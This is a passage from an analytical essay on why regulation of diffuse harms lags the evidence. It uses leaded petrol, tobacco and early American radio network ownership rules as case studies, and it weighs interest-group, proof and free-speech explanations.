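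The committee also warned that wider use might create a greater hazard, and that longer experience might show that even the small amounts of lead stored in the men's bodies caused chronic disease. It urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The *New York Times* headline read "Report: No Danger in Ethyl Gasoline". The Service never did the follow-up studies, and the company put its product back on sale that May. According to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Service recommended a maximum of three cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon. Ethyl accepted this at once, which relieved officials of the pressure to write a binding rule. In 1928 Cumming urged New York City to lift its ban, and the last important local restriction ended.

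### Forty years of research that industry paid for

For the next four decades, almost all research on leaded petrol came from companies that sold it or people they paid. The main figure was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's chief medical adviser until 1958. He ran a laboratory that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had founded with $130,000.

Kehoe held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can get rid of it, and that it does no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. But his comparison groups had also been exposed to lead. He compared men who handled the additive with other men at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead was normal. Critics told him in 1925 that the second group had been breathing it too. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village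 and found lead there as well, but their food and utensils contained it. When everybody carries some lead, such a comparison makes the harm look small or absent.

It also gave the companies an advantage, because they asked critics to prove that the petrol was dangerous while controlling most of the money and equipment needed to prove it. Cigarette manufacturers later used industry-funded doubt in much the same way.

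In 1936 a regulator directly helped the companies. A rival brand, Cushing, advertised that its petrol needed "no dangerous chemicals". Ethyl complained, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it described as "entirely safe to the health of motorists and the public". Stigler's theory includes this kind of help, in which a government hampers a substitute product. The order was also a content rule, and the Commission used it to enforce a false claim that leaded petrol was safe. Petrol buyers in the 1930s lost one of the few sources of information with a commercial reason to mention lead.

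The companies did not get everything they wanted. The Justice Department sued Ethyl in 1937 for using its control of the additive to dictate dealers' prices and marketing, and won in the Supreme Court in 1940. But the case protected dealers and competing fuels and did not address safety. By then at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead, and Ethyl claimed 90 percent in its advertising.

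### How leaded petrol ended

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to work out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish the argument. Patterson's findings meant that Kehoe's supposedly unexposed people had been carrying industrial lead. Patterson soon lost a long-standing Public Health Service contract and another from the American Petroleum Institute.

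Patterson and Kehoe testified in 1966 before a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was no evidence of a public danger. Patterson replied that harm from lead increases continuously with the dose, and that obvious poisoning is only the most severe form of it.

In 1979 Herbert Needleman, an American researcher on childhood lead poisoning, published a study of more than 2,000 children that used the lead in their milk teeth to measure past exposure. Children with more lead scored on average about five points lower on intelligence tests. Industry representatives dismissed the difference as small. A five-point fall would be hard to notice in one child, but across a population of 100 million it would raise the number with IQs below 70 from about 2.3 million to 4.8 million and reduce the number above 130 from 2.3 million to about 1 million. These figures assume that IQ follows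 a normal curve with an average of 100 before the fall and a standard deviation of 15.

Needleman, who co-wrote one of the main histories of leaded petrol, is not a neutral witness. His opponents accused him of manipulating data, and a later complaint that began with a law firm representing Ethyl led to a federal misconduct inquiry. Kovarik reports that the inquiry vindicated Needleman and that researchers in other countries reproduced his results.

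General Motors had meanwhile changed sides. It sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, for reasons it never made public. In January 1970, as Congress prepared strict limits on exhaust fumes, the company's president announced that new cars would use catalytic converters. These clean exhaust with platinum, which lead ruins. The Clean Air Act that Congress passed that December required a 90 percent cut in three pollutants, none of them lead, but a carmaker that relied on converters now needed lead-free petrol at every filling station.

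The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued two rules in 1973. EBSCO's *Leaded gasoline ban* dates the first, meant to protect catalytic converters, to 10 January and the second, meant to protect health, to 6 December. In late November, EPA (1973) announced a schedule that limited refineries to an average of 1.7 grams of lead per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978, compared with about 2.2 grams at the time. Kovarik gives a slightly different schedule, which starts in January 1975 and reaches 0.5 grams in 1979. The limit was an average over all grades, so a refinery that made half its petrol lead-free could put 1.2 grams in each leaded gallon and still meet a limit of 0.6.

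Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that the agency had to show actual harm. In 1974 a panel of federal judges threw out the health rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law allowed the agency to act on a significant risk before anyone had proved harm.

The strongest evidence about the source of people's lead came once the policy began to work. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37 percent. If nothing else had changed, petrol would have supplied about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood (0.37 ÷ 0.50 = 0.74). Other sources were probably falling too, so the true share may have been lower. But Kehoe's theory that most of the lead came from natural sources could not explain such a rapid drop.

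Those surveys influenced the policy. Early in the Reagan administration the EPA planned to relax the limits, and its head, Ann Gorsuch, told a visiting refiner that she would not enforce them. After newspapers published her remarks, the agency gave in to political pressure and accepted a compromise that sped up the phase-out. Superiors had asked Joel Schwartz, an EPA economist, to examine the burden on small refiners, but he reported on blood lead instead. On 4 March 1985 the agency announced that it would cut the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon to 0.50 that July and 0.10 in January 1986 (EPA, 1985). It expected the last step to spare 172,000 children harm in 1986 alone, according to *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985).

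The United States banned the remaining leaded petrol for road vehicles in January 1996. By then, average blood lead in young children had fallen from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002 and that Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

### The three dates

The first credible official warning was Clark's letter of October 1922. The first binding rules were the local bans of autumn 1924, which didn't last. The first lasting federal rule came in January 1973, a little over 50 years after the warning. National exposure first fell in the mid-1970s, about 53 years after Clark's letter. Part of that fall probably came from the rule that protected converters, because new cars were already using lead-free fuel while the courts had suspended the health limits until 1976.

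The response was far quicker for the workers. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont described the liquid in a private letter as very poisonous through the skin. New Jersey closed the Bayway plant in November 1924, less than three years after the letter and only days after the publicised deaths.

### Interests, missing proof, or both

The timing fits the organised-interests view well. For almost 50 years a few companies had a great deal to lose from a rule, and no comparable group stood to gain. The federal government then acted within three years of the largest carmaker needing lead-free fuel, though nothing about children's health had changed. In Wilson's terms, the issue moved from entrepreneurial to interest-group politics, with carmakers on one side and the makers of the additive on the other.

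But the carmakers needed converters only because Congress was about to require cuts in exhaust pollution, which they had worked for years to avoid. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The benefits of clean air were spread over the whole population and the costs fell on a few large companies, so Olson's logic suggests that the Clean Air Act should have failed. Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler's theory also does not easily explain the many consumer, civil rights and environmental rules of that period that passed despite industry opposition.

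Wilson's answer was policy entrepreneurs, and the history of leaded petrol has several. Muskie built a reputation on clean air. The campaigner Ralph Nader became far better known after General Motors hired private detectives to follow him. Including them makes the interests view more accurate but less predictive, because entrepreneurs are much easier to identify after a law has passed than to forecast. They also depend on publicity, which fits the attention view. In 1982 DuPont asked for the lead limits to be removed, and the administration was sympathetic, but an embarrassing news story helped to produce stricter limits.

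It is harder to tell whether the companies won because the public was unorganised or because nobody could prove the harm. Olson's citizen stays at home because she knows she has only $10 at stake, whereas a parent whose child had lost five IQ points had a great deal at stake without knowing it. Many parents would surely have fought the companies if they had known, so their silence is better evidence that proof was missing than that they had too little at stake to act.

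The companies were partly responsible for the lack of proof, however. The 1926 committee had told the government what research to do and who should pay for it. The government left the research to an industry with a strong interest in not finding harm, and Ethyl's influence with the Surgeon General must have made that easier. But the Public Health Service had already declined to run its own tests in 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, because a study would take too long. The measurements that eventually settled the question also needed techniques that nobody had in the 1920s.

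Lead paint offers a rough way to separate the two explanations. By 1925 doctors in Europe, Australia and the United States had published clear evidence that paint was poisoning children. Needleman and Gee report that most European countries and Australia banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, while the United States waited until 1971 to ban it indoors. The evidence was much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so a lack of proof cannot explain the American delay. The American lead companies formed a trade association in 1928 that fought restrictions for decades. The early bans elsewhere came mainly from rules to protect painters, who fell visibly ill at work, and children benefited as well. Because the countries also differed in other ways, this comparison can't prove that interests were decisive, but it suggests that good evidence alone was not enough.

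Each explanation accounts for part of the history of leaded petrol. The first federal limits came in 1973, before the blood surveys and six years before Needleman's study, so regulation could begin without conclusive proof. By the early 1980s most of the interests had taken their positions. Carmakers had used catalytic converters for years, and the additive makers were still lobbying to keep their remaining sales. Apart from bad publicity, the main new development between the 1982 plan to relax the limits and the 90 percent cut in 1985 was a set of blood tests showing that people's lead levels had fallen along with the lead in their petrol.

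## Tobacco and the view that regulators wait for proof

According to the proof view, regulators usually wait for evidence like the blood tests that supported the EPA's 1985 lead rule. American agencies have a practical reason to wait, because companies can challenge their rules in court. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in factory air from ten parts per million to one. Everyone accepted that large amounts of benzene cause leukaemia, but the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown that workers faced a significant risk at the old one. As a rough guide, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol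 vapour might well be. The agency then estimated the risk properly and issued the same limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

Officials can establish the cause of a concentrated harm with much less work. Chemists found the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide within days, and nobody needed statistics to connect it with the deaths. Lung cancer appears decades after a person starts smoking, and it also kills people who never smoked. In 1950 no doctor could tell from a tumour what had caused it.

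Defenders of the proof requirement add that it protects the public from officials' mistakes. The European Environment Agency's finding that false alarms were rare weakens the argument. But they were rare under agencies that mostly demanded good evidence, and agencies that demanded less would presumably raise more.

### What a rate can prove

Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people who are not. Suppose that each year 10 in every 100,000 non-smokers develop lung cancer, and 150 in every 100,000 smokers do. The relative risk is 15. If smoking had no effect, only 10 of those 150 smokers would have developed lung cancer, so smoking accounts for the other 140. The attributable fraction, the share of smokers' cases that are due to smoking, is 140 ÷ 150, or about 93 percent. The general formula is (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk.

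Nobody can identify the 140 people who got lung cancer because they smoked. A doctor can tell a smoker with lung cancer that the odds are 14 to 1 that smoking caused it, but the patient may still be one of the 10 whose cancer had another cause.

The share of cases that smoking causes in a whole population also depends on how many people smoke. If half do, smoking causes 140 of every 160 cases, or 87.5 percent. If one in ten does, a million people will have 150 cases among smokers and 90 among nonsmokers, and smoking causes 140 of those 240, or 58 percent. *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* gives similar estimates for other exposures, and attributes 65 to 86 percent of melanomas to sunlight.

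These calculations assume that smokers do not differ from non-smokers in some other way that causes lung cancer. The British statistician Ronald Fisher, who was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. If he had been right, smoking would have caused fewer of the 140 cases, or none.

A court can find that smoking more probably than not caused a patient's cancer if the relative risk is only a little above 2, and a relative risk of 15 is far higher than that. If regulators wait for proof, tobacco should therefore be one of the easiest diffuse harms to regulate, so what happened once the evidence was in is a good test of that view.

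### The studies of 1950

Lung cancer killed 612 people in England and Wales in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. German studies in 1939 and 1943 had compared the smoking histories of people with and without the disease, but according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-language scientists rarely cited them until much later. The British pathologist Ernest Kennaway also pointed to cigarettes in 1947. *Medicine and the Public* explains that his work carried little weight because it relied on statistical correlations, which few people then regarded as a legitimate kind of explanation.

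In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill reported a case-control study, which compares the past of people who have a disease with that of similar people who do not. Four hospital social workers interviewed 709 lung cancer patients at twenty London hospitals. For each of them, they also interviewed a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital.

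Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The gap looks small because almost every man in London smoked, the same problem as in Robert Kehoe's studies of lead. It is clearer in the odds, which were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers among the cancer patients and 622 to 27 among the others. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of 14, which for a rare disease is close to the relative risk. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, points out that researchers in 1950 did not yet have the methods to calculate and interpret this figure.

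Doll and Hill checked their findings carefully for errors. They interviewed 50 patients again at least six months later and got broadly similar answers. To check whether the interviewers had pressed cancer patients harder about smoking, they looked at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. The smoking habits recorded for these patients matched those of people without the disease. Cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the smoking came first, and Doll and Hill could think of nothing likely to cause both. By their rough estimates, the risk rose in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked. They also reported, without explaining it away, the awkward result that patients who said they inhaled were at no greater risk than those who said they did not.

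Ernest Wynder began the American study as a medical student and carried it out with Evarts Graham, a distinguished surgeon and heavy smoker. Among 605 men with the relevant types of lung cancer, 1.3 percent were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 percent of other male patients after adjustment for age. About half of the men with cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19 percent of the others. Thun puts the relative risk at nearly 7, though these percentages give an odds ratio of about 13. He thinks both studies found a risk too large to dismiss as bias.

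Most doctors and scientists dismissed it anyway. Thun says this was largely because most of them smoked. But some caution was reasonable, since the studies relied on hospital patients' memories and the method was new. Researchers responded by recruiting large groups of healthy people, recording whether they smoked, and tracking who died. These studies quickly confirmed the link and added heart disease and other illnesses to the list.

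Graham and Wynder also painted tobacco tar on mice for an average of 71 weeks, and about half developed tumours. "Our experiments have proved it beyond any doubt," Graham said in Time's *Beyond Any Doubt*.

### How the companies kept the question open

In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. The federal appeals court in Washington later described what followed in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). A planning memo referred to cancer as "you-know-what", and the companies agreed that none of them would advertise its own brand as less risky than the others. Smokers therefore lost warnings that competing companies would have given out of self-interest, as petrol buyers did when the Federal Trade Commission stopped Ethyl's rivals from criticising its product.

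On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page newspaper advertisement that reached an estimated 43 million Americans. They questioned the cancer research, assured smokers that cigarettes were safe and promised to pay for impartial studies. For more than forty years afterwards, they maintained that the danger was unproven.

The companies set up a research committee, which paid for "special projects" designed to produce helpful results and expert witnesses. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes Judge Gladys Kessler, who later tried the government's case, calling the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". Another joint body, the Tobacco Institute, publicised the doubts in press releases and trained company representatives to repeat them. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt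 is our product". The companies cited the apparent disagreement among scientists as a reason for more research.

When regulators must have proof, companies benefit from spending money to create doubt. An agency has to persuade judges that it has found the cause of a harm, while a company only has to keep the question looking unsettled. The cigarette companies could not control the research as the lead industry had, because governments, charities and universities were already studying smoking, so they tried to influence how the public understood the results.

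### The committee of 1964

Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, describe how slowly official opinion moved even without serious scientific dispute. In 1957 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, said the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as one cause of lung cancer. In 1959 he called smoking the principal cause of the rise in the disease. That year a group of leading statisticians and epidemiologists complained that the doctrine of refusing to judge the evidence until the last piece arrived "would be a novel one for science". Neither of the Surgeon General's statements led to a federal rule.

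In June 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission. His officials hesitated, and Luther Terry, the new Surgeon General, eventually appointed ten scientists to review the evidence. He chose them from about 150 people who had taken no public position, and the Tobacco Institute, medical associations and federal agencies could each reject any name. The process took more than two years, and campaigners saw it as another delay, but it made the conclusion hard for the companies to attack because they had helped to choose the scientists.

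The committee reported in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. It judged each association by five criteria: whether different studies agreed, how strong it was, how specific it was to the disease, whether the exposure came first, and whether it fit with other scientific knowledge. All 24 case-control studies and all seven studies that followed people over time linked smoking to lung cancer. In the latter, smokers died of the disease at an average of 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

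Parascandola and colleagues then examined how the committee had applied its criteria and found that the size of the effect mattered a great deal. They compared the 1964 conclusions with those of a 1982 report that used the same criteria. Neither report called smoking a cause of any cancer for which the pooled odds ratio was below 3. All six early case-control studies of cancer of the oesophagus linked it to smoking, but their pooled odds ratio was 2.38, and the 1964 committee did not call smoking a cause. By 1982 the ratio had reached 3.11, and the new report did. Bladder cancer had a ratio of about 2 in both years, and neither report listed smoking as a cause, though scientists have since clearly tied the disease to smoking.

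Officials took longest to accept the harms for which smoking raised disease rates the least, which is good evidence for the view that regulators wait for proof. That standard can also miss many victims, since even an odds ratio of 2 for a rare disease implies that smoking caused about half of the cases among smokers.

### What lawmakers did with the proof

If regulators wait for proof, strong regulation should have followed January 1964. One agency, the Federal Trade Commission, did respond quickly. It proposed a rule within days and issued it in June. The rule would have required every pack and advertisement to carry a warning that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases.

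Congress replaced this with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966, packs had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act required no warning in advertisements, barred the Commission until 1969 from requiring one, and prevented states from requiring stronger labels. The label helped the companies in court, where they argued that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. Until the late 1990s, smokers almost never won damages.

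In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give free time to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell in each of the next three years. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971. The ban also ended the stations' duty to carry the opposing messages, which is partly why the companies did not fight it harder. Consumption then rose again for a few years.

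The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but its own proof of harm helped defeat the attempt. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that the agency had no such power. The majority reasoned that if the 1938 drug law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them, because its findings showed that nobody could use them safely. Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so the majority concluded that it could not have meant the drug law to cover them.

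Other pressure came from outside the regulatory agencies. In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 states that wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and close the Tobacco Institute and the research council. The companies raised prices to cover the payments, and the higher prices cut sales. The World Health Organization adopted its Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. Countries that join it promise to put health warnings on at least 30 percent of the main faces of each pack, protect people from smoke indoors, and ban advertising as far as their constitutions allow. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

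Congress finally gave the FDA power over cigarettes in June 2009. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act banned misleading words such as "light" and most flavours, though not menthol. It also barred the agency from banning cigarettes or requiring the removal of all their nicotine. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill. Its competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect the company's lead. George Stigler described this kind of motive for supporting regulation.

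For the United States, the three dates are therefore 1950 for the first warning that English-speaking doctors widely noticed, 1965 for the first binding federal law, and 1967 for the first rule that probably cut exposure. The lags are 15 and 17 years, much shorter than for leaded petrol. If the German study of 1939 counts as the warning, each lag grows by 11 years. The 1967 ruling lost its effect in 1971, and the first federal law to regulate the product itself came in 2009, 59 years after Doll and Hill's study and 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. By then the proportion of American adults who smoked had halved, from 42 percent in 1965 to 21 percent. Much of that fall evidently came from publicity, taxes and changing attitudes rather than federal regulation.

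Some governments are now going further by banning tobacco sales to everyone born on or after a set date. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law in April 2026, as Partridge (2026) reported in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 shops may never sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The oldest of these people turn 18 that day, so no adult loses an existing right to buy cigarettes. The Maldives began enforcing a similar ban in November 2025. New Zealand passed one in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. Ireland was considering a ban in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026). GBC's *Disposable vapes and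 nicotine pouches banned as part of Smoke-Free Generation* (2026) reported in November that Gibraltar had a bill with the same birth date as Britain's.

Opponents of these bans no longer argue about cancer. In *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, written for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Bentley (2026) argues that the bans undermine adult freedom and ignore the failures of prohibition. More studies of lung cancer could not settle that disagreement.

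### When the victims were not smokers

Regulators treated smoke differently when it harmed other people. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those married to non-smokers. Later work suggested a smaller effect, and living with a smoker is now usually estimated to raise the risk by 20 to 30 percent. At a relative risk of 1.25, four out of five exposed non-smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway. This evidence is far weaker than the evidence on smoking, and the relative risk is well below the 3 that the earlier committees had in effect required.

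Yet bans came faster. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973 and Minnesota restricted it much more widely in 1975, years before Hirayama's study. Congress voted in 1987 to ban smoking on short domestic flights and extended the ban to almost all domestic flights from 1990. California banned smoking in most workplaces in 1995 and in bars in 1998. Ireland banned it in indoor workplaces nationwide, including pubs, in 2004.

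The history of an EPA report is the strongest evidence that these laws did not depend on proof that could survive in court. The report classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen in January 1993, and tobacco companies sued. A federal judge annulled key parts of it in 1998, criticising its methods. An appeals court reversed him in 2002, but only because the report was not a regulation that companies could challenge. Between the two rulings, California's bars stayed smoke-free and other places kept adopting bans.

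By the 1980s it was well known that inhaling a lot of tobacco smoke causes cancer, so it took much less evidence to believe that inhaling a little was also harmful. This is probably why officials accepted a relative risk of 1.25 for second-hand smoke, which they would have dismissed for an unfamiliar chemical. Defenders of the view that regulators wait for proof can fairly point to this, but it does not explain why so much less evidence led to stronger rules, when knowing that smoking causes cancer had led only to a mild warning label for smokers.

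The change of victim explains this better. Smokers had apparently consented to the risk and non-smokers had not, so a law to protect non-smokers did not look like interference with a private choice. Non-smokers were also the majority of voters and could smell the smoke, though they were still statistical victims. Flight attendants and bar staff were exposed every day at work, where they already had unions and safety laws. The restrictions also fell directly on smokers and building owners. City councils passed many of them, and the tobacco companies had less influence there than in Congress.

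According to the D.C. Circuit's account of their internal documents, the tobacco companies believed that public opinion about second-hand smoke could decide whether the industry survived. They created the Center for Indoor Air Research so that the studies they paid for would look independent.

### A campaign of doubt as fraud

In 1999 the Justice Department sued nine manufacturers and two of their joint organisations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law that Congress wrote to fight organised crime. The department accused them of conspiring to deceive the public about the health effects of smoking. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with almost 14,000 exhibits and testimony from 246 witnesses, mostly in writing. Judge Kessler found the companies liable in August 2006. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*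 quotes her calling the evidence "overwhelming".

Fraud law avoids the problem of attribution. The government had to show that the companies schemed to deceive people for money and used the post, telephone or broadcasts to carry out the scheme. The law punishes the scheme whether or not it works, so the government did not have to find a smoker who had believed the Frank Statement or estimate how many people would have quit without it. Such an estimate would have been almost impossible, since smokers were also hearing from doctors, newspapers and their families.

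The government did have to prove intent, which is usually hard. The appeals court doubted that a company could intend a fraud if no person in it did, so it looked for executives who knew that their public statements were false. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never met a colleague who denied that smoking caused disease. In 1971 the company's president, Joseph Cullman, said on television that cigarettes were no danger to pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research told him otherwise. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations warned its president in writing that a court might find their position false or misleading.

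The companies also sold "light" cigarettes as safer, although they knew that smokers made up for the lower nicotine by taking deeper or more frequent puffs. Government scientists understood this later.

The companies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered their statements. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* summarises the appeals court's 2009 ruling that the protection does not extend to deliberately false statements. The judges could apply this rule because they had evidence of what executives knew. They could not have applied it to someone who spread the same false claims sincerely. And when a population comes to hold false beliefs through thousands of honest mistakes, there is no one to sue.

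Even after finding who was responsible and that they had acted intentionally, the court could do less than the government wanted. The government had asked for $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, and later reduced its total demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler refused to order the programme or a public education campaign, because the law allows only remedies that prevent future violations. She did ban terms such as "low tar", and she ordered the companies to open their documents to the public and publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking, addiction, light cigarettes, nicotine manipulation and second-hand smoke.

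The companies fought over the wording for years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered an opening that said they had "deliberately deceived the American public". The version that Wigmore reprints in *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies* begins by noting only that a court had ordered the statement. Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017) reports that the appeals court accepted modified openings. It also explains that the law permitted corrections because a company that has to tell the truth about cigarettes will find it harder to mislead people about them at the same time.

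The statements began appearing in newspapers and on television in 2017, eleven years after the judgment and 63 years after the Frank Statement. Signs in shops followed in October 2023 and stayed up until June 2025. The order requiring the signs covered about 200,000 of the country's 300,000 cigarette retailers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*.

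Judge Kessler could therefore order corrections to prevent new lies, but not simply because millions of people still believed the old ones. One manufacturer, Liggett, had admitted before the trial that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. Kessler found that Liggett had taken part in the fraud but was unlikely to repeat it, so she did not order it to issue corrections.

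## Media ownership and the view that rules about belief should come slowly

Many lawyers and philosophers think courts and regulators should have no wider power over what people believe than Judge Kessler had over the cigarette companies. They consider the fifty-year delay in regulating leaded petrol a failure, but think a long delay before a government acts against a false belief protects the public from the government's own mistakes.

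### The argument for delay

The argument has four steps:

1. To act against a false belief, a government needs an official who decides what is false.
2. Officials make mistakes and have interests of their own.
3. Open dispute tends to correct errors, including those of officials.
4. A government should therefore need stronger grounds to act on a belief than to act on a poison.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of open debate in *On Liberty* (1859). If a suppressed opinion is true, he argued, people lose the chance to correct an error. If it is partly true, which he thought was the most common case, they lose the part that the accepted opinion leaves out. Even if it is wholly false, people who never hear their own view challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

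Mill expected the reply that governments constantly act on uncertain judgments, as when they levy taxes or go to war. He answered that treating an opinion as true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it is true so that nobody may try. This is the best reason for treating beliefs and poisons differently. Chemists can go on publishing evidence against a mistaken ban on a chemical, but a mistaken ban on a claim also silences the people who would have shown that the claim was right. The Federal Trade Commission did something like this in 1936, when it stopped Ethyl's rivals from criticising leaded petrol.

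American judges turned the idea into a rule about timing. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech, and that "only an emergency can justify repression". Since 1969 the Supreme Court has let governments punish people for advocating lawbreaking only when they mean to incite it immediately and are likely to succeed. Mill similarly would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the state punish someone who said so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Under these tests a government may act against speech that is about to do concentrated harm, but not against speech that does harm gradually.

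### Four objections

If regulation requires an emergency, diffuse harm will never qualify. A population that slowly becomes worse informed is never a day away from disaster, so there is always time for more discussion. Defenders of restraint can accept this, and would say that governments should never regulate some kinds of belief and that bad laws should be delayed forever. But then they are defending a permanent exemption, and they need to show that something other than the state will deal with the harm.

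Mill relied on open dispute to correct mistaken beliefs, though he did not think it always worked. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. Open research on tobacco helped to halve smoking in the United States, largely without federal regulation, but cigarette companies could also cite the dispute over smoking's harms for forty years as a reason to delay regulation.

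Private companies make mistakes and have interests too. When the Public Health Service stayed out of research on leaded petrol, the companies that sold it took over the research. A defender can reply that a company cannot jail its critics and that its rivals can expose it. That reply depends on competition, but the cigarette manufacturers had agreed not to compete on safety, and a town with one newspaper may have nobody else to expose anything.

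The claim that rules about belief need an official judge of truth applies to content rules, and critics of Australia's misinformation bill, which the government dropped in 2024, relied on it heavily. It does not apply to structural rules, such as one that bars any company from owning television stations that reach more than 39 percent of households, because an official can enforce that rule by adding up the households each company reaches. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument therefore has no reason to delay structural rules. Mill may even give them a reason to hurry, since open dispute requires opponents who can reach the same listeners.

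Media concentration is therefore a useful test of whether fear of censorship delays rules about belief. If one owner controls most of what people hear, the harm is diffuse and epistemic, but governments can limit ownership without ruling on what is true. If fear of censorship causes the delay, ownership rules should have come sooner than content rules and should have lasted.

### Radio networks, 1926 to 1943

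Congress worried about who controlled radio almost as soon as the industry existed. In 1926 Luther Johnson, a Texas congressman, warned that if one selfish group came to dominate the stations, "woe be to those who dare to differ with them". The Radio Act of 1927 required every station to have a federal licence and barred regulators from licensing anyone a court had found guilty of monopolising radio. Nobody had yet measured any effect of radio ownership on what Americans believed. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC) had opened the first national network only three months before the Act.

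The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over licensing in 1934, began investigating the networks in March 1938. It found that 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network, and that these stations used more than 97 percent of all night-time broadcasting power. NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 percent of that power. Their contracts usually tied a station to one network for five years and forbade it to carry any other network's programmes.

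In the autumn of 1939 the smaller Mutual network won the exclusive right to broadcast baseball's World Series. NBC and CBS enforced contracts that kept their stations from carrying the games, so thousands of people in places with no other station could not hear them. Mutual used its own contracts similarly. None of its stations in the Buffalo area wanted *The American Forum of the Air*, in which prominent people discussed topics of general interest, but its contracts prevented a willing rival station from broadcasting the programme.

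On 2 May 1941 the Commission announced it would refuse a licence to any station whose network contract barred other networks' programmes, lasted more than two years, or stopped the station from rejecting a programme it thought unsuitable. It also stopped networks from owning two stations that covered much the same area. The Commission said it objected to the exclusive contracts whether Mutual's programmes were better or worse than its rivals', so no official had to judge the programmes' quality.

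The Commission held 73 days of hearings before it acted, and 45 of the 96 witnesses came from the national networks. But the evidence concerned contracts, transmitters and programmes that people could not hear. Nobody had shown that listeners knew less or believed more falsehoods as a result.

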